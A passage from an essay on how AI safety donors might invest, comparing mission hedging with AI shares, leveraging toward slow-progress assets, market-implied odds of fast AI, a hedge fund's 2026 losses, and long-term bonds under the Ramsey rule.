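Whether the AI basket beat the borrowed portfolio depended on what the borrowed portfolio held. He tried the *global market portfolio*, a mix of the world's shares and bonds, and a *factor portfolio*, which picks the kinds of shares that have tended to beat the market, such as those with low prices relative to company assets. The AI basket lost to the factor portfolio even on optimistic estimates of volatility and correlation. Against the global market portfolio, the result depended on both volatility and correlation. The middle column below gives his volatilities as values of R over ten years.

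| Yearly volatility of AI progress | Equivalent R | Correlation at which AI shares win |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 | 0.25 or more |
| 15% | 2.6 | 0.3 or more |
| 10% | 1.9 | 0.5 or more |
| Below 10% | Below 1.9 | None that is plausible |

(The essay gives gamma as 1.5 in its list of inputs and as 2 in the appendix that justifies them, so the thresholds are less exact than they look.)

Dickens explained that borrowing made the other portfolios hard to beat. He expected the global market portfolio to earn 12 percent a year and the factor portfolio 19 percent, both with enough borrowing to reach 30 percent volatility and after paying 2 percent interest on the loan. He expected the AI basket to earn 7 percent before borrowing, and the same loan terms would raise that to about 8. If AI progress is fast, the basket would then have to beat its own average by several points just to match the global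 market portfolio.

He also compared the donor to a bakery. If the bakery has a 10 percent profit margin and wheat is its only cost, a 5 percent rise in the price of wheat cuts its profit almost in half, so it badly needs a hedge. But if AI progress is 5 percent faster than expected, each of the donor's dollars is worth only about 5 percent more.

Under the compound-until-AGI function, the AI basket was the better marginal investment only if its volatility was around 300 percent. With inputs fairly favourable to hedging, Dickens found that the ideal final portfolio had 124 percent in the diversified portfolio and 18 percent in the hedge, with the excess over 100 percent borrowed. These figures rose to 291 and 57 percent with more optimistic returns, and changed to 164 and 6 percent with inputs less favourable to hedging.

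These results are consistent because a hedge can belong in the final portfolio without being the best next step. A donor who holds too much of one company and has borrowed nothing can gain a lot by diversifying and borrowing, and those changes come before the hedge. In Dickens's earlier model, diversifying also came first at the margin, although the model's summary put 5 to 20 percent of an ideal portfolio's risk into mission-correlated assets. If those assets are twice as volatile as the rest, 20 percent of the risk takes about 11 percent of the money.

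He ended up 70 percent confident that safety donors should not hedge at the margin, and 60 percent confident that they should not hold extra AI stocks for any reason. He was 90 percent confident that his minor assumptions together made hedging look better than it is.

### What the 2022 result means for leveraging

Mission leveraging does better on the same test. Dickens assumed correlations with AI progress of 0.2 for the large existing holdings, 0 for the global market portfolio and minus 0.1 for the factor portfolio. Moving money out of the large holdings and into a diversified portfolio therefore already reduces a donor's exposure to fast progress, which a donor with R below 1 wants anyway.

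At R = 1/3 and a volatility of 30 percent for each, the large holdings have a mission-correlated return of about minus 1 percent a year, compared with zero for the global market portfolio and about plus 0.5 percent for the factor portfolio. For this donor, diversifying adds between 1 and 1.6 points a year to the ordinary benefit. For a donor with R = 3, the signs reverse and diversifying subtracts the same amount, though on Dickens's figures it is still usually worth doing.

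The correlations behind this are unreliable. Dickens found that the S&P 500's correlation with AI progress turned from positive to negative when he started the data in 2012 instead of 2008. If the true correlation were 0.2, an estimate from ten yearly observations would have a standard error of about 0.3, so estimates of -0.1 and 0.5 would both be unsurprising.

For the same reason, a few more years of data would help less than one might hope, though they could still matter because the relationship may have changed. In 2022 Dickens noted that AI was a small part of the business of companies like Google and did not yet drive their share prices. AI is a much bigger part of their business now, so a correlation closer to 0.5 than to 0.2 is more plausible for AI shares today. A higher correlation would make the right tilt larger, whether toward or away from AI shares, and would make a mistake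 about the sign of ln R more harmful.

### Why small donors end up with extreme positions

The mission term has gamma in the denominator, and a small donor's gamma is close to zero. Taken literally, the formula implies that this donor should put unlimited money into whatever has the best total return.

The formula breaks down because returns diminish with all donors' combined money. In the comment that Dickens quotes, posted under *Seeking feedback on new EA-aligned economics paper*, Linch Zhang concludes that a small donor should avoid assets that rise and fall with other donors' money. He makes an exception for a donor who is the only sizeable funder of a cause and doesn't expect others to join. He says that donor should be about as cautious as someone investing for retirement.

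In the notation above, a small donor should judge any asset a by

$$\mu_a+\rho_a\sigma_a s-\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_a,\,r_{\text{pool}}),$$

where r_a is the asset's return and r_pool is the return on all the money that will fund the same work. If the total is positive, the donor should buy as much as possible, and if it is negative, none. At the pool's best portfolio the total is zero for every asset, and a small donor's choice makes no difference. Dickens makes the same point when he says that the answer for a small amount of money is either 100 percent hedging or none.

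The shares in the first table are therefore targets for the whole pool, and a small donor mainly needs to know whether the pool is above or below the target. Suppose the pool has 60 percent of its money in AI companies and an ordinary investor would have 20 percent. The mission term would have to be 40 points to justify the difference. With ρ = 0.5, that requires an R of about 12.5 at gamma = 2, and about 3.5 even at gamma = 1. (R here has to be the ratio at equal total spending. Otherwise crowding is counted twice, once in R and once in the covariance.) If a small donor believes that R is 3 and gamma is 2, then mission hedging is right for the pool, but the pool already holds too much AI stock, so this donor should hold none.

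In a reply to Zhang, Harris argued that the exercise may lead back to an ordinary portfolio. If the major donors' money is roughly invested in the world market, then a small donor who avoids correlation with them is avoiding market risk, as any cautious investor does. His assumption about major donors was reasonable when he wrote, but it poorly describes AI safety money in 2026, much of which is in two AI companies. Harris also thinks that small donors should have somewhat lower risk aversion than large ones, but not thousands of times lower. Small investment accounts limit how much risk a person can take, the models may be wrong, and if every small donor made the same extreme bet, donors' combined portfolio would hold too much of it.

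### Limits on borrowing

The 2022 case against hedging depended mostly on donors being able to invest borrowed money. Dickens expected the global market portfolio to earn 5 percent a year without borrowing, and the AI basket to earn 7 percent with much more risk. He wrote that donors with strict limits on borrowing should probably hedge at the margin, but he didn't think many of the important donors had such limits. American brokers usually lend up to the amount of the investor's own money, wealthy clients can borrow more, and anyone can buy a fund that borrows internally.

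His earlier model had led to the opposite conclusion, that a ban on borrowing usually makes hedging a bad idea. In that model, with gamma at 1.5, the hedge belonged in the portfolio only if its correlation with the target was about 0.9.

The difference comes from the hedge. In the earlier model, the hedge was a combination of bets with no expected return, such as buying oil shares and selling the market short, so money put into it didn't earn the market's 8 percent. In the 2022 study, the hedge was a basket of ordinary shares that earned as much as other shares. A limit on borrowing therefore favours volatile mission-correlated assets with high returns over those with low returns.

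A donor can sell AI shares and buy other shares without giving up expected return, whether or not they can borrow. But if the assets that pay off when progress is slow earn less than shares do, a donor who can't borrow has to give up some return to buy them. Selling AI shares also has a limit, because a donor with 10 percent of their portfolio in them can sell only that 10 percent. Going further means selling them short, which can lose more than the original stake if AI booms.

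The results also depend on interest rates. Dickens assumed that borrowing would cost 2 percent a year, close to what one large broker charged in May 2022. If the rate were 4 percent and his expected returns stayed the same, the global market portfolio would earn about 7.3 percent at a volatility of 30 percent, and the AI basket about 7.6 percent, so the global market portfolio would lose its advantage from borrowing. This calculation overstates the effect because, as Dickens pointed out, bonds should also earn more in the long run when rates are higher. The factor portfolio would still be far ahead, based on his estimates of its return.

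Borrowing on the scale the formulas recommend is also dangerous. With free, unlimited borrowing, Dickens's ideal portfolios had 296 to 538 percent in diversified assets and 5 to 24 percent in the hedge, and he warned against treating these figures as practical bounds. At 538 percent, a fall of about 19 percent in the assets would wipe out the donor. Even at the 30 percent volatility target, which for American shares meant holding about 1.6 times the investor's own money, a portfolio would have lost 96 percent between 1929 and 1932. When he capped borrowing at one dollar for each dollar of the donors' own, the best portfolio for donors as a group had nothing in the hedge, even with the inputs that most favoured hedging.

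### Which assumptions matter most

The base case has R = 3, gamma = 2, ρ = 0.5, a volatility of 25 percent and a horizon of ten years, which gives a mission term of +17 points. The table below changes one assumption at a time and shows how the donor's holding of AI shares would differ from an ordinary investor's.

| Assumption | Range | Change in AI shares, in points | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly return on AI shares, compared with what the ordinary investor expects | 3 points worse to 3 points better | −7 to +41 | 48 |
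| R | 0.5 to 5 | −11 to +25 | 36 |
| gamma | 2 to 1 | +17 to +35 | 17 |
| Correlation of AI shares with AI progress | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to +17 | 17 |
| Years until the two worlds are that far apart | 20 to 5 | +12 to +25 | 12 |
| Volatility of AI shares | 40% to 20% | +11 to +22 | 11 |

Only the expected return and R can change the direction of the tilt. The other assumptions change its size. The gain is proportional to the square of the correlation, so a fall from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts it by 84 percent. Volatility changes how many shares to buy but not the gain, because a donor can hold fewer shares if they move more. For a small donor, the composition of the pool matters more than any of these, since it can turn a buyer into a seller without any change in R.

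The shape of the success function, the training delay and donor crowding don't have their own rows because they affect the best portfolio through R, and they are why R's range is so wide. Settling them would help a donor choose a portfolio more than a more precise estimate of the volatility of AI shares would.

The expected return is at the top because the ordinary term is very sensitive to it. At gamma = 2, one extra percentage point of return a year adds 8 points to the holding. Being certain that R is 3, with a correlation of 0.5, raises the holding as much as about 2.2 extra points of return a year would. A donor who thinks the market underestimates the return on AI shares by that much therefore has as strong a reason to buy them without considering the mission.

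Dickens found something similar. With a fairly low volatility of AI progress (10 percent) and a correlation of 0.2, AI shares had to beat the stock market by only 1 point a year to look better than the global market portfolio. They had to beat it by 10 points to look better than the factor portfolio, or by 3 if the assumptions favoured hedging. The best portfolio is similarly sensitive for a donor who leans toward slow progress. With R = 1/3, gamma = 2 and a correlation of 0.5, believing that AI shares will beat their fair return by just over 2 points a year cancels the tilt.

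## Is this a bet on AI timelines, a bet against the market, or neither?

The return a donor expects from AI shares is separate from R, but people who discuss investing for AI safety often mix the two up. A commenter on *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* had been confused because people used "mission hedging" to mean buying AI shares for either of two reasons. Some thought money matters more if AI advances quickly. Others thought they knew a "secret", that the rest of the world underestimates AI progress. Dickens replied that he had deliberately left out the secret because it needs an entirely different approach. He edited his introduction to explain that he was asking whether to mission hedge AI, not whether to invest in it in general.

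People who hold either view usually also believe fast progress is likely, but a donor can hold any one of these three beliefs without the other two.

A donor can have short timelines and still have no reason to invest differently from anyone else. This is true of a donor who is 70 percent sure of fast progress, thinks share prices already reflect those odds, and believes that R is 1.

Another donor gives fast progress only a 10 percent chance, but thinks AI shares are priced as if the chance were 2 percent. She should buy some, even with R at 1. She expects to lose the bet nine times out of ten but to come out ahead on average.

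A donor who agrees with the market that the chance is 10 percent, and believes that R is 3, should also buy AI shares. He expects no extra profit from them, but he wants more money if AI progress is fast because it does more good in that case.

### Adding prices to the two-state rule

The two-state rule assumed that the donor agrees with the market-implied odds. To drop that assumption, let p be the donor's probability of fast progress and q the market-implied one. Ignoring interest, a claim that pays $1 only in the fast world costs q dollars today, and a claim that pays $1 only in the slow world costs 1 − q. The donor can therefore afford any pair of amounts that satisfies

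$$q\,W_f + (1-q)\,W_s = W_0.$$

The donor still maximises pR·u(W_f) + (1−p)·u(W_s). At the best split, the last dollar spent on fast-world claims does as much expected good as the last dollar spent on slow-world claims:

$$\frac{p\,R\,W_f^{-\gamma}}{q}=\frac{(1-p)\,W_s^{-\gamma}}{1-q}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{W_f}{W_s}=\left(R\times\frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}\right)^{1/\gamma}.$$

The fraction, or *belief factor*, is the donor's odds of fast progress divided by the market-implied odds. When the donor agrees with the market, it equals 1 and the rule reduces to the old one. The donor should favor assets that pay off in the fast world if R times the belief factor is above 1, and assets that pay off in the slow world if that product is below 1.

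Suppose a donor gives fast progress a 40 percent chance and prices imply 20 percent. The donor's odds are 2 to 3 and the market-implied odds are 1 to 4, so the belief factor, the ratio of the two, is 2.67. If R is 1/3, the product of R and the belief factor is 0.89, so the donor should tilt slightly toward assets that pay off when progress is slow, even though they think fast progress is twice as likely as prices imply. If R is 1, the product is 2.67 and the donor should hold AI stocks purely for profit.

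This is because a dollar spent on slow-world claims does more expected good. It pays $1.25 in a world that the donor thinks has a 60 percent chance of happening, where each dollar does one unit of good, for an expected 0.75 units. A dollar spent on fast-world claims pays $5 in a world with a 40 percent chance, where each dollar does a third of a unit, for an expected 0.67 units. Fast-world claims return more money on average ($2 per dollar, against 75 cents), but each dollar they return does a third as much good.

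A sensible donor will also wonder whether market prices reflect information they lack. The table shows how the best split of $1 million changes if the donor moves halfway or all the way to the market-implied odds. Gamma is 1, and each cell gives the money in the fast world, then in the slow one.

| Donor's final probability of fast progress | R = 1/3 | R = 1 | R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (no deference) | $0.91m / $1.02m | $2.00m / $0.75m | $3.33m / $0.42m |
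| 29% (halfway, in log odds) | $0.60m / $1.10m | $1.45m / $0.89m | $2.75m / $0.56m |
| 20% (full deference) | $0.38m / $1.15m | $1.00m / $1.00m | $2.14m / $0.71m |

At R = 1/3, the more a donor defers to the market, the stronger the case for leveraging. So among donors with short timelines, those who aren't confident they can beat the market have more reason to bet on slow progress than those who are.

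For this donor, the break-even value of R is 1/2.67, or 0.375, which is below the entire rough range of 0.5 to 5. A donor who is sure that prices understate fast progress by this much should therefore lean toward AI shares at any R in that range, and should lean toward slow progress only if something such as heavy donor crowding pushes R below 0.375.

### Short timelines don't make AI shares cheap

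The belief factor compares the donor's views with those reflected in market prices, not with other forecasters' views. A donor who expects transformative AI in 2029 when most forecasters say 2035 may still agree with the investors who set prices. In his reply to the confused reader, Dickens also pointed out that effective altruists' forecasts were close to those of AI experts, and that some investors were extremely optimistic about AI.

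Forecasters also answer a different question, because they estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, whereas a share's price depends on one company's profits. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who runs the hedge fund Situational Awareness, told his investors in November 2026 that superintelligence will arrive in 2028. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that he expects most of today's companies to lose their value before then. He is betting on Anthropic and expects Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, to lose value too. A donor who shared his timelines but bought Nvidia would be making the opposite bet on that company.

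Good news about AI doesn't always raise share prices either. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* reports that an Anthropic researcher announced he had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous maths problem, using the company's Claude model, and that Anthropic's shares fell. It also warns that competitors could take away Anthropic's profits, and that a state would probably end up controlling any company that dominated the economy. In that case, even very fast progress might pay shareholders little.

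The speed of AI progress affects AI share prices, but some large price moves have nothing to do with it. In November 2026 Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 percent in one day, when the company reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and fell 8.4 percent the next day, according to Khaleej Times' *Nasdaq, S&P 500 fall as Nvidia-driven AI rally unwinds* (2026). But NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* traces part of the earlier fall in AI shares to investors' worries that development would slow down, after comments in September by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI.

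A donor can have a belief factor above 1 while agreeing with every investor. Suppose investors all think fast progress has a 30 percent chance, and expect to be 1.7 times as rich if it happens as if it doesn't. An extra dollar is worth less to them in that world, so they won't pay the full 30 cents for a claim that pays $1 there. With logarithmic utility they will pay about 20 cents, which makes the market-implied probability 20 percent. A donor who believes 30 percent then has a belief factor of 1.7, and earns a profit on average for holding a risk that other investors don't want. If investors expected to lose their jobs to AI, they would pay more than 30 cents and the effect would reverse. Long-term interest rates should also respond to expected fast growth, so they are another way to estimate what investors believe.

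### Getting paid before the money is needed

A donor who is right that AI shares are underpriced still needs them to rise while there is time to spend the money. Dickens's *Quick thoughts on investing for transformative AI (TAI)* describes two scenarios in which buying AI shares works and four in which it fails.

| Scenario | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|
| AI takes off before markets can react, or prices never reflect it | The shares don't pay in time, so the belief factor shrinks |
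| Donors can't spend the gains fast enough to prevent extinction | R falls |
| AI makes everyone so rich that money is irrelevant | R falls |
| Prices were right all along | The belief factor is 1 |
| Takeoff is slow, and investors catch on later than the donor but early enough for the gains to pay for safety work | The belief factor is above 1 and R keeps its value |
| AI turns out well, and money can still fix other problems | The shares pay, but money does less good than in the slow takeoff |

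Dickens thought money would be much more valuable in the slow takeoff than in the world where AI has already turned out well. His rough guess of 25 percent covers both scenarios, so the best case for buying AI shares is only part of it.

The rule can include the risk that prices move too late. Suppose that in some fast worlds AI shares still trade at today's price when the donor has to spend. The tilt neither gains nor loses in those worlds, so the belief factor is multiplied by the share of fast worlds where prices move in time. If that share is half, the belief factor in the 40 percent example drops from 2.67 to 1.33 and the break-even R rises from 0.375 to 0.75. If the share is below three-eighths, the donor should lean toward slow progress even at R = 1.

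The share could well be high. The reader who raised the "secret" suggested that other investors might discover it well before AI speeds up the whole economy, in which case a donor would have years to spend the gains. But the same reader warned that it is easier to judge what something is worth than when others will agree.

The hedge fund Situational Awareness bet early with borrowed money. Aschenbrenner argued in a 2024 essay that investors, businesses and governments underestimated how quickly AI would transform the economy (Buchwald 2026, *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained*). His fund gained 193 percent in 2025 and 439 percent in the first half of 2026, then lost 67 percent in July. Because it had borrowed to buy shares, its banks demanded more collateral, and it had to sell most of its public holdings to a rival. The German article *Von plus 439 auf minus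 67 Prozent* reports that the shares it sold rose by 20 percent or more on the day of the sale. Aschenbrenner wrote afterwards that being too early is the same as being wrong.

Even the amount of borrowing is unclear. The German article puts it at about four dollars of shares for each dollar of capital, while Mint's *From Nvidia to gold*, describing the letter, reports that the fund owned shares worth 1.6 times its capital and had bets against other shares equal to its capital. Part of the loss came from the bets against other shares, because several of the software companies involved rose by up to 50 percent. None of this was news about whether superintelligence will arrive in 2028. A donor who borrows to back a view on AI could be right about both the technology and the price and still lose all the money they meant to give.

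A donor whose bet pays off has to decide when to sell. As prices move toward the donor's odds, the belief factor falls toward 1 and the profit motive disappears. Suppose the donor in the example has R = 1/2, which makes the product 1.33 and justifies a small tilt toward AI shares. If AI shares then rise until prices imply 40 percent, the product falls to 0.5, and the donor should sell them and buy assets that pay off when progress is slow.

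### Are AI shares underpriced?

The boldest claim comes from MacAskill and Davidson, who said on the Forethought podcast that the market is missing returns of perhaps 10 to 100 times. If AI shares would pay 10 times their price in the fast world, that price implies at most a 10 percent chance of that world, because a higher chance would make the shares cost more. If they would pay 100 times, the limit is 1 percent. For a donor who thinks fast progress has a 40 percent chance, the belief factor is then at least 6 in the first case and at least 66 in the second.

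A belief factor of 6 would outweigh most opinions about R, but Carol N's crowding argument can offset it by lowering R. If other donors spend ten times as much in the fast world and gamma is 1, crowding divides R by ten. For a donor who would otherwise put R at 1, the product of R and the belief factor is then 0.6, so they should lean toward slow progress even though AI shares are underpriced. The tenfold difference assumes that other donors have nearly all their money in AI. With a fivefold difference, the product is 1.2, which slightly favours AI shares.

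A reader of her reply objected more bluntly that if outsize returns were that easy to get, everyone in a position to follow MacAskill's advice should instead "launch a competitor to Jane Street", a large trading firm. The comparison is a bit unfair, because such firms learn quickly whether their trades work, while someone who bets on a ten-year trend gets very few results to learn from. That makes it hard to rule out such a bet and equally hard to show that anybody is good at making one. Dickens had written earlier that he wasn't sure anyone in history had been demonstrably good at predicting long-term trends.

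He had a similar argument in May 2026 over *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens 2026), which proposed a schedule of yearly donations that left out investment returns. A commenter, OscarD, thought this a serious omission because specialist AI funds could reasonably return 50 to 100 percent a year. OscarD based that range on the past performance of funds such as Situational Awareness (SALP) and added a rough calculation. If AI, robotics, chips and their suppliers make up 3 percent of the world's capital today and grow to be the vast majority of it after an intelligence explosion, owning them would return about 30 times the investment over a decade.

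Thirty times in ten years is about 40 percent a year. A return of 50 percent a year would be 58 times over the decade, and 100 percent a year would be over 1,000 times, so the argument supports a lower return than OscarD claimed, though he thought more targeted bets could do better. The argument also assumes an intelligence explosion. Today's shareholders would get the whole gain only if the companies grew without selling new shares. American companies have recently been selling new shares at a record pace, largely to pay for AI, according to Federal Reserve data cited in Mint's *AI stocks look cheap, but skeptics say it’s a mirage*.

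Dickens replied that OscarD couldn't both rely on past performance and treat AI as an exception. If past performance is a guide, the right estimate is the long-run market return of about 5 percent a year after inflation. If AI is an exception, the case has to rest on something other investors haven't noticed, and everyone can see that AI funds have done well. He cited research by the economists Fama and French, who found that shares with very good returns over three to five years tend to do worse than the market afterwards.

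Two months later, Situational Awareness lost most of its money. At the end of September 2026, an investor who had been in the fund since the start of 2025 still had about 5.5 times the original stake, but one who had joined at the end of June had only 35 percent left. The loss supports Dickens's warning about extrapolation, but the results of one fund that borrowed heavily are weak evidence of whether AI shares in general were too expensive.

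Prices from late 2026 are better evidence. When Dickens wrote his list of scenarios, Nvidia's price-earnings ratio, its share price divided by its yearly profit per share, was 56, and he took this as a sign that nobody was overlooking the company. On 20 November 2026 the ratio was 15, the lowest since at least 2014 (Phillips 2026, *Nvidia Stock Has Crashed 48% and Now Trades at 15 Times Earnings*). The rise and fall around Huang's return would have taken it to about 18. Measured against the profits analysts expect over the next year, Nvidia's ratio fell from 25 in January to 9.8, and Alphabet's from 28 to 18, according to Mint. Vanguard, a large asset manager, argued in *Economics and markets* (2026) that share prices already reflected much of AI's promise, but that was in July, before most of this fall.

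At a price of 9.8 times next year's profits, Nvidia's shares would earn an investor about 10 percent a year if profits stayed flat and the company paid them all out. So investors must expect profits to shrink, or want a very large reward for the risk. One sceptic quoted in Mint, a credit analyst, counts commitments to build 171 gigawatts of new data centres, against 83 gigawatts of extra demand by 2030. If he is right, chip makers' current profits come from a building boom that will end, and the shares are not cheap.

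Anthropic allows a more direct comparison, because Aschenbrenner has published numbers for it. He calls the company "shockingly cheap", as IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* reports, and thinks its revenue could be running at $1.2 trillion a year by the end of 2027, or $420 billion under heavy restrictions on AI. Analysts expect $130 billion for the whole of 2027. His figures are year-end rates, so comparing them with the analysts' total requires a rough conversion. If revenue grew smoothly over 2027 from the current rate of about $80 billion a year, the year's total would be about $410 billion in his main case and $205 billion in the restricted one, or 3.2 and 1.6 times the analysts' figure.

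This is a real disagreement with the market, and it will be settled within about a year. Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share and closed at $91.88 on 27 November, so his letter hadn't persuaded many investors by then. He also has strong reasons to be optimistic in public, since Anthropic is one of his fund's largest holdings and he is married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive.

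The fall in AI shares changes a donor's best portfolio even if R and the donor's timelines stay the same. Suppose, for illustration, that it lowered the market-implied chance of fast progress from 20 to 12 percent. For the donor who puts that chance at 40 percent and has R = 1/3, the product rises from 0.89 to 1.63. The best portfolio for $1 million was one that would be worth $0.91 million if progress is fast and $1.02 million if it is slow. After the fall, it is one that would be worth $1.52 million and $0.93 million. A donor who was leveraging before the fall would now do better to buy AI shares, unless the news behind the fall also makes fast progress less likely. If the leaders of the AI companies really do slow down, and the donor cuts the 40 percent to about 27, the product returns to 0.9.

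## Are long-term bonds a bet on slow AI progress?

A donor who has sold all their AI shares and wants to bet further on slow progress without selling short has to buy something that gains value when AI progress is slow. Long-term government bonds are the obvious candidate. They have no direct link to AI companies, and in economic theory their prices depend on what people expect of the distant future.

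The *real interest rate* is the interest rate minus expected inflation. A lender who earns 5 percent in a year when prices rise 3 percent can buy about 2 percent more at the end. An *inflation-linked bond* raises its payments along with consumer prices, so its quoted yield is a real interest rate. The American ones are called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS). Ordinary *nominal* bonds pay a fixed number of dollars, and their yield includes the inflation investors expect.

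When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value because new ones pay more. *Duration* measures how much. A bond with a duration of 20 loses roughly 20 percent when rates rise by one percentage point. A zero-coupon bond makes a single payment at the end, and its duration is the number of years until then. At a real rate r, with continuous compounding, $1 that arrives in T years is worth

$$P = e^{-rT}$$

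today. For a 30-year bond, a one-point rise in r cuts the price by 26 percent and a one-point fall raises it by 35 percent. Treasury bills that mature in a few months hardly move at all, so a bet on interest rates needs long bonds.

### Why expecting riches or ruin should raise interest rates

Suppose a household considers saving one more dollar for a year. It gives up a dollar of spending now and gets e^r dollars next year. If it expects its spending to grow at a rate g, each of those later dollars is worth only e^(−θg) as much, where θ is gamma for the household's own spending. The household also discounts next year by e^(−δ), partly from impatience and partly because it may not be alive. It is content with its saving when the dollar now and the dollars later are worth the same:

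$$1 = e^{\,r-\delta-\theta g} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r = \delta + \theta g.$$

According to the *Ramsey rule*, people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or expect everyone to die. With fewer people willing to lend, real interest rates rise and long-term bonds lose value. Long-term bonds could therefore pay off if slow AI progress made those expectations fade and rates fall back.

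In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied the rule to AI. With δ at 1 percent and θ at 1, a jump in growth from 2 to 30 percent a year raises the real rate from 3 to 31 percent. The highest real rate in their data was below 5 percent, and the US 30-year real rate was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong.

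They also built a model with uncertainty, in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. If it arrives, there is a 15 percent chance that everyone dies, and otherwise growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 percent. The table shows how much this changes the 30-year real rate, compared with a world where transformative AI never arrives. The last column uses the price formula to convert that change into the loss on a 30-year zero-coupon bond.

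| Chance of transformative AI, seen from late 2022 | Rise in the 30-year real rate | Fall in the bond's price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points | 14% |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points | 28% |
| 45% by 2043, from forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra | 3.1 points | 61% |
| 50% within ten years | 6.5 points | 86% |
| 50% within five years | 13.0 points | 98% |

In the model, the real interest rate is similar whether AI turns out well or badly. With Cotra's forecasts, it is 5.8 percent if AI is certain to be safe and 6.3 percent if AI is certain to kill everyone. So a donor can at best infer from long-term bond yields that investors expect fast AI progress, not whether they expect it to be safe.

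The model is better at ruling out extreme views than moderate ones. With no AI, it predicts a real rate of 2.8 percent, 1.2 points above the actual rate at the time. Chow and colleagues call this a known fault of simple models and look only at the differences between scenarios. But a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043 moves the predicted rate by less than that error, so investors could have held that view in 2022 without the yield revealing it. A 50 percent chance within ten years would be much easier to detect.

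The evidence for the rule comes from periods of ordinary growth. In the essay's data for the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The periods overlap and the four economies move together, so the chart has far fewer independent observations than dots. The paper that followed, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), used changes in forecasters' growth expectations and bursts of valuable patents to get better evidence of cause and effect. It also used inflation forecasts covering 89 countries to calculate real rates for more countries, and again found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates.

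The evidence on expected death is thinner. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on schooling. People who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both groups were planning around their own deaths in a world that would carry on, so this evidence supports only part of the theory.

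The essay suggested that readers who thought investors were wrong could borrow cheaply to fund safety work immediately, or bet that real rates would rise. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written that he was betting against 30-year government bonds. A donor who buys long-term bonds as a bet on slow progress takes the opposite position.

### What a 30-year bond pays in each world

If investors learn that AI progress is slow, assume they discount a 30-year zero-coupon real bond at 2 percent a year, and if they learn that it is fast, at 7 percent. (The Ramsey rule gives 7 percent for growth of 6 percent a year, with δ at 1 percent and θ at 1, so this fast world is much milder than the essay's.) A bond promising $1 is then worth 55 cents in the slow world and 12 cents in the fast one. Until investors learn which world they are in, its price is the average of the two values, weighted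 by the market-implied chance of fast progress. The table illustrates this arithmetic and is not a published estimate.

| Market-implied chance of fast AI | Yield before the answer is known | Change in price if slow | Change in price if fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.05% | +2% | −77% |
| 10% | 2.27% | +8% | −76% |
| 20% | 2.56% | +18% | −74% |
| 50% | 3.64% | +64% | −64% |

A long-term bond pays off under slow AI progress only to the extent that its price already reflects the chance of fast progress. If investors think fast progress is very unlikely, they already expect slow progress, so it would barely raise the bond's price.

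This limits what a leveraging donor can gain. Take a donor with $1 million, an R of 1/3 and a gamma of 1, who agrees with the market and keeps whatever is not in the bond in cash. If the market-implied chance of fast progress is 50 percent, the donor should put 79 percent of the money in the bond, which gives $1.5 million if progress is slow and $0.5 million if it is fast. This is the slow tilt from the first example, and it does as much expected good as having 14 percent more money in both worlds. If the chance is 10 percent, the donor should put 85 percent in the bond, which gives $1.07 million if progress is slow and $0.36 million if it is fast. The gain is then equivalent to only 3 percent more money in both worlds. No fairly priced asset could do much better at those odds, because even a donor who gave up everything in the fast world would have only 11 percent more in the slow one.

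A donor who thinks fast progress is much more likely than prices imply shouldn't buy the bond. Under the rule with prices, a donor who puts the chance of fast progress at 40 percent when prices imply 10 percent should bet against the bond, even if R is 1/3.

The example also assumes that investors learn immediately whether AI progress will be slow or fast. If they find out after ten years, the bond has only 20 years left to run. At a market-implied 10 percent chance of fast progress, it then beats cash by 7 percent if progress is slow and trails it by 61 percent if progress is fast. A donor who wants to maintain the same exposure has to keep replacing old bonds with longer ones.

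Estimating the market-implied chance of fast AI from the current yield requires the slow-world rate, which nobody knows to within half a point. At a 30-year real yield of 2.27 percent, the implied chance is about 26 percent if the slow-world rate is 1.5 percent, 10 percent if it is 2 percent, and zero if it is 2.27 percent. The end-of-2022 yield of 1.6 percent is far too old to use for a purchase today, though expectations of fast growth had apparently still not shown up in interest rates by this spring. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an episode recorded on 31 March, discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet visible in rates.

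### What happened to yields when new models came out

Treasury yields have fallen, on average, around major AI model releases, whereas the Ramsey rule predicts that a surprisingly good model would raise them. The July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of that size raises the price of a 30-year zero-coupon bond by about 3 percent. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had the model.

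To test whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured the change in yields around them. For windows of 15 trading days on either side, chance alone would produce a result this extreme about 4 percent of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds. A second test, which shifts the yield series back and forth against the release dates, gives 8 percent. With 30 days on either side, the figures are 13 and 15 percent. These results are decent but not overwhelming evidence that the pattern was not luck.

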